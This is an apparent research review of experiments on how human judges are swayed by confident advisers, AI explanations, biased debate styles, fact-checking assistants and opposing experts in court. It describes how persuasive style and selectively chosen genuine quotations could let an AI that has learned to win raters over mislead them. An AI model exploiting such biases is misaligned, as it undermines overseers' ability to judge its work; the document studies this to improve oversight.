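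The adjustment can also go wrong. In another staged-crime experiment that Cutler and Penrod describe, Wells and Leippe (1981) had a cross-examiner point out witnesses' mistakes about minor details of the scene. The share of jurors who believed witnesses who had misidentified the thief fell from 71% to 58%, but the share who believed accurate witnesses fell much more, from 75% to 38%. Witnesses who remembered the minor details well were slightly worse at identifying the thief. A judge who catches an AI critic in a small slip might dismiss a true and important criticism. A judge might also trust a serious claim they can't check because the critic got every small, checkable point right.

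In all these experiments, somebody told the jurors about the error. Sah and colleagues tested what happens when finding out is difficult. They asked people to estimate the weight of strangers from photographs of the head and shoulders, and then gave them an estimate from a fictional adviser who, they said, had seen the whole body. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure and hesitant ones about 30% sure. For each level of confidence, one adviser was right about five photographs in a row and another was wrong about all five. The researchers measured the adviser's influence as

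|final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |adviser's estimate − first estimate|.

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears an adviser say 170 and settles on 165 has moved three quarters of the way to the adviser's guess, so the adviser's influence is 0.75.

In the second of two studies, with 377 people, some participants learned after each photograph how close the adviser had been, some never learned, and some could give up one lottery ticket to find out. That was a lot to give up, because accurate estimates earned at most two tickets per photograph. Participants who gave up a ticket got the information only after their final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs. The table shows the advisers' average influence.

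| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When the information was free, accurate advisers had an influence of 0.82, compared with 0.53 for inaccurate ones. The difference between confident and hesitant advisers was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants also rated advisers who were confident and wrong as the least credible. When participants had no information, confidence made a large difference to influence, while accuracy made none.

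Among participants who could buy information, only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Confident advisers therefore had more influence and faced fewer checks. They moved people who never bought information about twice as far as hesitant advisers did (0.83 against 0.42), but confidence made no difference among those who bought it. Participants chose whether to buy, so buyers and non-buyers may have differed in other ways. However, the researchers assigned advisers at random, so confidence itself must have discouraged people from checking.

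People's stated trust was also a poor measure of the advisers' influence. When participants had no information about the advisers' accuracy, they rated confident advisers only slightly more credible than hesitant ones (3.54 versus 3.20 out of 5), but followed the confident advisers' advice much more closely. An experimenter who only asks judges how much they trust a critic could therefore underestimate how much the critic influences them.

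Confidence hurts a speaker's credibility only when the listener learns that the speaker was wrong. Raters of AI answers will often be like the participants who never learned this, because developers collect ratings mainly for questions that have no answer key. A rater can sometimes investigate a criticism, but this takes time, and Sah and colleagues' results suggest that raters will investigate least when the critic sounds most sure.

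### What readers infer from an AI's explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recorded the probability that a language model assigned to its own answer, which users normally don't see. They then had the model explain the answer, and asked people to estimate from the explanation how likely the answer was to be right. The study included 301 people and used explanations from three models. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and the models answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

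The researchers looked at two gaps between the models and their readers. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how well their confidence matches accuracy. If readers give an average probability of 80% to answers that are right 60% of the time, they are overconfident by 20 points. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In this example, a reader who gave every answer 60% would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

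Steyvers and colleagues found that readers overestimated language models' accuracy when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made readers even more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. A critic that explains an imaginary fault at length might gain credibility in the same way, although the study tested explanations of answers, not criticisms.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure their wording sounded, without displaying the model's confidence as a number. When explanations sounded unsure where the model's own confidence was low, and sure where it was high, both gaps narrowed. The improvement in discrimination is more useful to judges, because a model that hedged every explanation equally could correct readers' overconfidence without helping them tell which answers were wrong.

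The models in these experiments are now old, and the researchers expected most participants to lack the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. The researchers also included many questions on which the models were unsure, so readers probably overestimated accuracy by more than they would in ordinary use. The remedy also depends on how well the model's own confidence tracks its accuracy. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports an experiment in which four language models tended to overestimate how well they would perform, as did people who did the same tasks. If the early critic that Saunders and colleagues trained had matched its tone to its own scores, it would have sounded sure of at least one objection that a labeller rejected.

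### Style in debates between AI systems

Debate should make it harder to win on tone alone, because an opponent can attack a weak argument however well it is presented. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether presentation still affects the verdict. The researchers took four short detective stories with known culprits and had one language model accuse the culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. The debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches in a style meant to exploit a common bias in judgement. Some versions emphasized the first information the judge received (anchoring), some contained faulty reasoning, some used technical-sounding jargon, and some were longer. They rewrote each accuser's speeches equally often.

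Each of 369 people read one debate, chose the suspect they thought guilty, and earned a small bonus if they were right. On average, the altered style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise have split evenly, about 59 in 100 would choose the side using the altered style. Switching that style to the other side would move verdicts by twice as much, or about 17 points.

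The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for faulty reasoning to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant. Only about a fifth of the judges saw each style, so the study could not show which styles work or whether some work better than others. The estimate for length is also hard to interpret because the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, and some judges may have responded to that reason rather than to the length.

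Two features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. First, the researchers tested each altered debate on six language models and regenerated it unless at least one model's verdict moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The human judges therefore saw only debates that had already swayed a model. Second, the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to the new wording or point out fallacies the rewriting had introduced, and debate relies on such replies. The result shows that a second speaker is not enough to cancel the effect of style, but one who could answer the altered speech might do better.

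The cases were also difficult. The researchers chose the innocent suspect whom readers of the original stories had most often suspected, and the judges were right only about half the time. Style probably has more influence when the evidence leaves people this uncertain, which is also when they most need help.

Judges who later identified the side with the biased style had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the style may have protected them. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Only 30% of judges who saw an altered debate correctly identified the side with the biased style.

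Speaking order appeared to matter more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. However, each story used only one order, so this comparison is between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier.

Of the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that a protocol could direct judges towards such evidence, but they have not yet tested this. The gap may instead exist because careful readers tend to look for physical evidence and also reach better verdicts for other reasons.

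## What human raters do when an AI assistant is wrong

Liu and colleagues suggested directing judges towards the physical evidence in a case. Fact-checking experiments have tested a similar approach by giving some people an AI assistant's conclusions and others only the sources it found. The assistants in these experiments made many mistakes, so the results also show how much harm a wrong assistant does.

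### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People over-rely on an assistant when its mistakes make them less accurate than they would be alone, and under-rely on it when they don't use its correct answers. To measure both, researchers sort the cases by whether the assistant's verdict is correct. Where it is wrong, they compare people who have the assistant with people who don't, and count any loss of accuracy as over-reliance. Where it is right, they measure under-reliance by counting how often people with the assistant still answer wrongly.

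A rater's overall accuracy combines both kinds of case:

accuracy = share of cases where the AI is right × rater accuracy there + share where the AI is wrong × rater accuracy there.

Someone who always copies the AI scores 100% where it is right and 0% where it is wrong, so their overall accuracy equals the AI's. Most people neither always copy the AI nor ignore it, and people with the same overall accuracy can use it in very different ways.

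In an early example, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people judged claims that others had written to be hard to verify from Wikipedia. Some saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, or a short ChatGPT explanation of why the claim was true or false. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had read the same paragraphs and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

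Participants judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They needed about one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the paragraphs. The explanation looks like the better aid overall, but its effect on accuracy depended on whether ChatGPT had reached the right verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
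|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many said an explanation had convinced them because it quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotation or the reasoning was faulty. People who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. Showing people the paragraphs along with the explanation didn't reliably keep them from being misled.

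Each group had only 16 people, and GPT-3.5 is weak by today's standards. A better model would contradict itself less often, which would remove the clue that helped people most.

### Conclusions or evidence

*Human-AI Complementarity*, the Google DeepMind study, examined the same problem on a larger scale with more realistic material. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users, and three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then trained a version of the Gemini model to break a sentence into separate claims, search the web, pick out relevant quotations, explain what these showed about each claim and give a verdict. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as a measure of the model's confidence.

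The AI got 87.7% of the sentences right, while people recruited online got 75.1% right. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of the human raters was about eleven points better. It therefore made sense to send these sentences to people, and the researchers wanted to know whether the AI could still help with them.

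Ten separate groups of about 72 raters each worked under a different condition. One group worked alone, one saw the AI's search results, and one saw those results with quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and the last saw two AI reports that argued for opposite verdicts. Both the instructions and the display warned raters that the AI's output could mislead them.

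The table shows the results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences. The 45% figure follows from the others by the formula above and is not in the paper.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

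For search results and quotations, the formula gives 0.605 × 79.3 + 0.395 × 64.0 = 73.3, which matches the reported figure. For unaided raters it gives 67.4%, which fits the 67.3% in the paper's appendix. A chart caption gives 69.3% for unaided raters, which seems to be an error.

Raters who saw both the AI's reasoning and its verdicts gained the most accuracy when the AI was right and lost the most when it was wrong. The gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, so their overall accuracy was not significantly different from that of unaided raters. Overall accuracy alone therefore would not show that the AI had changed many of their answers.

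Search results with selected quotations were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that an AI can find good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who see only the evidence can draw a better one. Search results without the quotations made little difference.

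The study doesn't show which display is best overall, because the lead of quotations over reasoning with verdicts (73.3% against 69.8%) could be due to chance. It is much more certain that verdicts with reasoning did harm when the AI was wrong. Verdicts with a confidence score also led to over-reliance, but the over-reliance on verdicts alone was not statistically significant. A bare verdict may be easier to set aside than one with reasons or a number, although bare verdicts also seemed to do some harm.

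Whether raters should see the AI's reasoning and verdicts also depends on how often the AI is right. If the percentages in the table stayed the same for a more accurate AI, raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts would become more accurate than those who saw only the quotations once the AI was right about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than a single rater who saw its reasoning and verdicts. Showing raters everything would therefore be the best choice only in that narrow range. This calculation is rough, since raters might respond differently to a better AI or to easier sentences.

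### Bonuses and practice

To test whether over-reliance simply reflects a lack of effort, the Google DeepMind researchers offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus probably did make people try harder, since unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

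Raters also became better at fact-checking during the project. By the third round of experiments, their unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. The quotations no longer made a reliable difference, and the fullest display, which included reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Raters who move towards the AI's verdicts also move towards its accuracy of 60.5%, so better raters can lose more accuracy this way. An assistant that helps new raters may therefore make the same people less accurate a few months later, even if the assistant has not changed.

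The researchers also tested a combination in which people rated the 280 sentences and the AI decided the rest. The combination was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw search results and quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Practice may explain much of the difference between 89.3% and 91.3%, because the second figure comes from a later round open to people who had already taken part. In the third round, when all raters had more experience, the figures were 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations.

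Sending only the doubtful cases to people also misses errors in the cases where the AI is more confident. The reported percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that people checked. The other 125 or so went unchecked. A false criticism from a confident critic would be missed in the same way.

This line of research now continues outside Google DeepMind. Sampura Research's *Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment* announces a new nonprofit founded by researchers who left the company. The nonprofit has an initial grant of $11 million and plans to spend its first six months building better judges, which may be people, AI systems or combinations of the two.

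### Arguments for both answers

Another way to counter a persuasive but wrong explanation is to show people the case for the other side. Si and colleagues did this by asking ChatGPT to explain both why a claim was true and why it was false. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims where it had been right. People with both explanations did about as well as those with the Wikipedia paragraphs on the first group of claims, and somewhat worse on the second.

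One of the two explanations always had to defend the wrong answer, and some of these defences resemble hallucinated critiques. For example, one true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. When told to explain why the claim was false, ChatGPT wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted it. It also counted proposals for future missions as visits. A reader can spot these mistakes without knowing about Neptune, but other false explanations were harder to catch. ChatGPT defended a false claim about a baseball manager by repeating that he ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth, and this misled some participants.

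The raters in the Google DeepMind study who saw two opposed reports were right 64.9% of the time, the lowest of any group, though not significantly lower than unaided raters. A single report with reasoning and a verdict had helped raters when the AI's verdict was right and harmed them when it was wrong. Raters who saw two opposed reports did about as well as unaided raters in both cases. They may have stopped reading, because the two reports contained twice as much text as the next-longest display. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

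The first of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) had a more encouraging result. The researchers gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked without using the internet, and then estimated again. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before they started. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

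Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. The two-sided arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but they made people more accurate on questions the model had answered wrongly, without a comparable loss on the others. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

The two-sided arguments also made people less willing to follow the model. On average, participants who had not read them multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about five, which would move someone from 50% to about 83%. Those who had read them multiplied the odds by about three, which would move someone from 50% to about 74%. Because the model was usually right, the final probabilities of those who had read the arguments were on average further from the truth.

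Across both groups, participants correctly answered 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. By the formula above, they must have been right on about 82% of the other questions. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to see how people had reached the right answer. In 20, the model had argued for the correct answer this time. In 40 others, people had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. The researchers point out that looking for contradictions will work less well on a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives people competently.

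None of these experiments let the two sides answer each other, as they can in a debate with several turns.

### When people do their own research

People in the conversation experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and could not check the model's claims elsewhere. Recchia and colleagues removed both limits in their second experiment. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, paying $17.50 per question. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, participants read an answer by GPT-4 with its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

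Their own research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This also happened in a later wave, when participants could earn another $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Someone who has read a wrong answer may check its claims, find that several are true, and come to trust the conclusion too. The name program from the start of this report could mislead a careful rater in this way, because a search would confirm that Python sets have no guaranteed order.

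The experiment cannot rule out that the questions GPT-4 got wrong are also ones on which a web search tends to mislead non-specialists. If so, people would have become more confident in the wrong answer even without seeing GPT-4's. To test this explanation, researchers would need to compare how people's beliefs change on these questions with and without GPT-4's answer.

The lists of things to look up didn't help. Participants with a list were right 73% of the time and those without one 74%, and in the first wave those with a list did slightly but significantly worse. They moved just as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as the others, but less far towards its right ones. Specialists who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-specialist in a useful direction.

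Ten other people answered the questions using only online research. They were also right 73% of the time, but their individual scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. Scores in the main groups clustered around 74%, as we would expect if most people usually ended up agreeing with GPT-4, since someone who always agreed would score 75%.

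Ten people are too few for a firm comparison. But if the pattern is real, the difference matters for training despite the similar averages, because people who follow the same AI will tend to make the same mistakes, and these do not cancel out as scattered ones do.

### Earlier, more hopeful results

Recchia and colleagues designed their experiments partly in response to a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. In that study, people who could talk to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone on questions about long texts and questions from a broad test of factual knowledge. The result seemed to show that ordinary people could get reliable answers from an unreliable model by questioning it carefully.

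Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found little sign of this on the factual questions. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. In a second dataset, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers suggest that many people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. People who do this can be more accurate than either they or the model would be alone, even if they never detect an error in the model's reasoning. But it works only as long as people know things that the model does not, and this advantage shrinks as models improve.

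The number of messages is indirect evidence, because people may also have sent more messages when a question was hard. On the questions about long texts, conversation length was not clearly related to accuracy, so the simple rule may not explain the results there. Other research suggests that Bowman's result was unusual. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

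### Explanations that point to the evidence

The harm may come from a particular kind of explanation, and people might do better with one that shows them where to look. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw an AI verdict, a score for how certain the AI was, and two boxes they could click to read the evidence behind the verdict. One group also saw an explanation of how passages in the evidence supported the verdict. Another saw an explanation of how these passages made the AI more or less certain, and the rest saw a sentence that only restated the verdict and score. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The verdict was wrong for half the claims.

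| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the study did not detect any increase in over-reliance from the explanations. Warren and colleagues think that explanations tied to specific passages may make it easier to notice when the AI has misread them, and some participants described catching errors this way. Participants also read far more of the evidence than people usually do when an AI system gives them links. In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on such links, while 64% of participants here opened both documents for every claim. Those who saw an explanation were less likely to open everything, so the explanation may have replaced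 some of the reading.

This result is compatible with the Google DeepMind finding that reasoning with a verdict did serious harm, because the two studies made different comparisons. In Warren and colleagues' study, the group without an explanation still saw a verdict and a certainty score. In the Google DeepMind study, verdicts with a confidence score were enough to cause over-reliance. All three of Warren and colleagues' groups may therefore have relied too much on the AI, which the experiment couldn't detect because no group worked without it. Participants could also avoid a wrong verdict by asking for more research, which is easier than working out the right answer. The result does show that such explanations don't always make matters worse for people who already have the verdict and the evidence.

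*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who had only the source document with people who also had a language model's explanation. Those with the explanation trusted the AI more, accepted more of its answers and were worse at detecting its errors. This fits the earlier findings by Si and colleagues and makes it unlikely that the weakness of GPT-3.5 alone explains them.

Warren and colleagues also warn that an explanation built from evidence could be very persuasive if it cherry-picked passages or took them out of context. Their participants often noticed when the AI did this, but each claim came with only two documents, and noticing would be harder with longer or more complex material. Some participants found evidence more credible because it contained statistics, although they had no information about where the numbers came from. A display that shows only quotations carries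 the same risk. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI selected quotations to inform its own verdict, and nobody had rewarded it for making raters agree. An AI that had learned to win raters over could do so by choosing which genuine quotations to show them.

### Fact-checkers and critics

All these assistants answered factual questions or judged whether statements were true. None was trained to find fault with another model's work, which limits what we can learn from the results about false criticism.

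A fact-checking assistant can wrongly reject a true statement or wrongly accept a false one, whereas a critic's false reports all push the judge towards rejection. The experiments' results are grouped by whether the AI was right and aren't broken down by type of error. The drop to about 45% in the Google DeepMind study therefore combines both types, and we can't tell from these figures whether people resist one more than the other.

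Factual statements also have sources outside the answer, so raters can read a quotation and ignore the AI's interpretation of it. Criticism of a program or an argument often depends on reasoning instead. If a critic of the name program only highlighted the line that creates the set, the evidence would be accurate, but a rater who half-remembers that sets are unordered might still reach the wrong verdict.

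*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reviewed 191 questions on which the AI had low confidence. AI suggestions helped when they drew attention to the relevant part of the material, so that people could check it. They did harm when checking them took more effort than answering the question unaided, or when they distracted people from careful reasoning. On tedious questions that a careful person could have answered alone, people seemed to use even wrong suggestions as a shortcut. Similarly, a criticism that points to a specific line may help judges, while one that depends on how a whole program behaves may mislead them.

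There is much less direct evidence about critics. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a machine-learning paper based on the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have pulled all the ratings towards the same value. With only four people and no correct rating for comparison, the trial cannot show whether the critique made the raters more accurate or only made them agree.

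## How well jurors detect unsound expert testimony

American courts let jurors weigh expert testimony partly because they assume that a trial will expose weak evidence. The Supreme Court stated this assumption in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two young people with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and offered testimony from eight experts who linked the drug to the defects. The lower courts ruled against them because other scientists did not generally accept the experts' methods. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was too rigid to be the only test. It told trial judges to assess scientific evidence themselves by considering, for example, whether tests could prove the theory wrong, whether other scientists had reviewed the work and how often the method produced errors.

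The Court knew that trial judges would sometimes admit bad science. It trusted the traditional safeguards of cross-examination, contrary evidence (often from an opposing expert) and instructions on the burden of proof to deal with evidence it called "shaky but admissible". *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013) reviews experiments on these safeguards and reports two new experiments. A developer who has a second AI model challenge a critic's claims makes much the same assumption as the Court.

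### Flaws that people miss

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) tested whether people eligible for jury service could see flaws without help. Their mock jurors considered a workplace harassment case in which an expert described an experiment on men's behaviour towards women. In the sound version, some men saw sexualised advertisements and others saw ordinary ones, and a woman then interviewed them all. The researchers also wrote three flawed versions:

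- *Missing control group*: every man saw the sexualised advertisements, so there was nobody to compare them with.
- *Confound*: a different woman interviewed each group, so any difference in the men's behaviour might have been a response to her and not to the advertisements.
- *Experimenter bias*: the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations could have influenced the interview.

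Jurors rated the research lower and the expert less credible only when the control group was missing. None of the flaws changed their verdicts. Kovera reports in *Expert Evidence* that people who enjoy demanding mental work recognise a missing control group better than others do.

Trial judges and lawyers, who are supposed to protect jurors from bad science, have done little better. Austin describes an experiment in which Florida judges read a similar expert's proposed testimony. The quality of the research did not affect how often they would have admitted the testimony, and when they rejected a flawed study, they rarely mentioned the flaw. Only 8% identified the missing control group, for example. Judges with some scientific training were better at telling sound research from flawed.

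When researchers gave the same materials to lawyers, 95% said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony, whatever its quality. Most said they would do this routinely with any expert who hurt their case. Margaret Kovera, who worked on many of these experiments, writes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* that the lawyers questioned the validity of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. Because they objected to sound and flawed studies alike, their objections were not evidence of a flaw. The same was true of the critic that Saunders and colleagues forced to find fault.

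Psychologists explain the jurors' results with two similar models of persuasion, in which people examine an argument's quality if they are able and motivated to, and otherwise rely on shortcuts. In an experiment that Austin describes, students read either three or nine arguments about introducing a compulsory final exam. Those who expected to sit the exam were more persuaded by strong arguments than by weak ones, however many there were. Those who thought the exam was ten years away were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even if the arguments were weak.

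Jurors are usually motivated to evaluate expert testimony carefully but may not be able to. Austin cites Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) to argue that jurors who struggle to evaluate complex testimony rely on simpler cues, such as the expert's credentials. A confident manner is another cue. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, similarly warns that jurors may fall back on superficial signs of credibility when testimony is confusing. Raters who are paid by the item may lack the motivation as well as the ability.

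Austin cites a finding that mock jurors are less critical of scientific evidence when it is presented in a trial than when it is presented elsewhere, perhaps because they assume that the judge has already checked it. Raters might likewise assume that a company has checked the criticisms in its official rating tool.

### Sensitivity and scepticism

A safeguard can fail even if it makes jurors trust flawed evidence less, because they may also come to trust sound evidence less. Researchers call this general loss of trust a scepticism effect, and they call it a sensitivity effect when jurors get better at telling sound evidence from flawed evidence. An experimenter has to vary both the quality of the evidence and whether the safeguard is present to distinguish the two effects. The table shows invented conviction rates for a trial in which an expert testifies for the prosecution.

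| | Expert's study is sound | Expert's study is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 60% | 60% |
| Safeguard that causes scepticism | 40% | 40% |
| Safeguard that causes sensitivity | 60% | 30% |

An experimenter who tested only the flawed study would see fewer convictions with either safeguard and might call both a success. The column for the sound study shows that the safeguard in the second row also made jurors discount good evidence. The gain in sensitivity is

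(sound − flawed, with the safeguard) − (sound − flawed, without it).

The gain in sensitivity is 0 points in the second row and 30 in the third. Real safeguards can both increase sensitivity and reduce trust in sound studies. If the rates with a safeguard were 50% for the sound study and 25% for the unsound one, the gain in sensitivity would be 25 points, but jurors would also have lost some trust in the sound study.

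Scobie (2018), in *Considering Forensic Science*, quotes an argument by the psychologists Cutler, Dexter and Penrod that it takes less effort to become sceptical of evidence than to become sensitive to its quality, because people can become sceptical by just believing the evidence less, without re-evaluating it.

Instructions on the burden of proof, the least tested safeguard, could at best make jurors more cautious, because they set how sure jurors must be before convicting and don't help them decide which evidence to trust. In one survey of people called for jury duty, fewer than a third of those who had served in criminal cases knew which side had the burden of proof.

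Austin also reviews experiments with a standard warning about the reliability of eyewitnesses. One found that the warning had no effect on verdicts, and another that it made jurors sceptical without making them more sensitive to the quality of the evidence. In a third, jurors who heard the warning before the evidence paid more attention to how well the witness had seen the crime, while those who heard it afterwards only became more sceptical. A warning may therefore help more if it tells people what to look for before they see the evidence. What the warning says probably matters too, since the raters in the Google DeepMind study had a general warning that the AI could mislead them and still over-relied on it.

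### Opposing experts

Unlike lawyers, experts notice flaws in research. Kovera reports that they identify these flaws when asked to testify against the research. However, it is difficult to get jurors to use what the experts say.

Cutler and Penrod tested how opposing experts affect jurors' use of eyewitness evidence. When a defence expert explained what makes eyewitnesses unreliable, jurors paid more attention to how well the witness had seen the crime. But when a prosecution expert then pointed out the limits of that research, jurors trusted the eyewitness less overall and paid less attention to the viewing conditions, which undid the benefit of the first expert's testimony. In a similar experiment by Devenport and Cutler (2004), an opposing expert lowered jurors' opinion of both the other expert and psychology as a science.

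These two experiments varied the eyewitness evidence but not the quality of the expert's own research. Levett and Kovera (2008) varied that quality in a written transcript of a child sexual abuse trial. The defence expert described a sound study, one without a control group, or one with a confound because the researchers had not varied the order of the interview questions. Some jurors read no opposing expert testimony. Others read testimony from a prosecution expert who did not discuss the defence expert's methods, and the rest read testimony from one who did.

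Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether the defence expert's study was sound or flawed and whether or not the prosecution expert had discussed its methods. If the safeguard had worked as the Supreme Court expected, discussing the methods would have made jurors trust the flawed studies less, with little effect on their trust in the sound one. There was weak evidence in jurors' ratings of the research that criticism of the methods helped them notice a missing control group, but the difference was only marginally significant.

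Levett and Kovera concluded that hearing an opposing expert had made jurors sceptical of all expert testimony. The verdicts alone don't establish this, because jurors might also have convicted if they simply believed the prosecution's expert. In either case, they did not distinguish between sound and flawed research.

A year later, the same researchers had people watch a sexual harassment trial as jurors. Again, an opposing expert made jurors rate the original expert as less competent and the defendant as less liable. This time, an opposing expert who discussed the methods also helped them see that a study with a control group was better than one without, but this didn't affect their verdicts. Similarly, people in a test of an AI critic might learn to recognise bad criticisms when asked about them, but still rate the answers the same as before.

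*Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) reports a similar scepticism effect, in work that probably overlaps with the harassment experiment. Levett also tried several ways to improve opposing experts' testimony, but the results were too weak to recommend them.

According to Kovera, jurors who hear two opposed experts tend to think that both are "hired guns", or that scientists have not reached a consensus. Either suspicion is reasonable in a court where each side chooses its own expert, but neither helps a juror work out which expert is right. Disagreement between two AI critics may be even less informative if a developer instructs one to attack an answer and the other to defend it, because they will then disagree about every answer. It would be more informative if both were free to agree.

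An opposing expert can also damage another expert's credibility without reducing that expert's influence. In a simulated age discrimination case, Greene, Downey and Goodman-Delahunty (1999) found that jurors thought the plaintiff's expert less credible when another expert testified for the defence, but awarded similar damages. In an earlier experiment on age discrimination, expert testimony for the plaintiff raised the damages, and an opposing expert did not bring them back down. Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between what people said about confident advisers and how far they followed the advice.

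### When rebuttal works

An opposing expert may help jurors more by showing them a flaw as well as describing it. In an experiment by Jones and Kovera (2015), cited in the Association for Psychological Science article, an expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws in a study and explain why they undermined its conclusions. This made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the research. It is a single experiment, but it is consistent with *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which found that people benefited when an AI suggestion drew attention to something they could check.

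Scobie had some success without a demonstration. The experiments concerned anthropometric facial comparison, in which an expert uses facial measurements to argue that two images show the same person. This method lacks proper validation, as do many others that crime laboratories use to identify people. Jurors seem unaware of this. In a survey Scobie cites, they put the risk of a false match at less than one in a million for five such methods.

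In two experiments by Scobie, participants rated facial comparison as less reliable after an opposing expert had criticised it. Participants' explanations of their verdicts in the second experiment showed that they had learned from the opposing expert, but many still struggled with scientific methods and had unrealistic expectations of forensic science.

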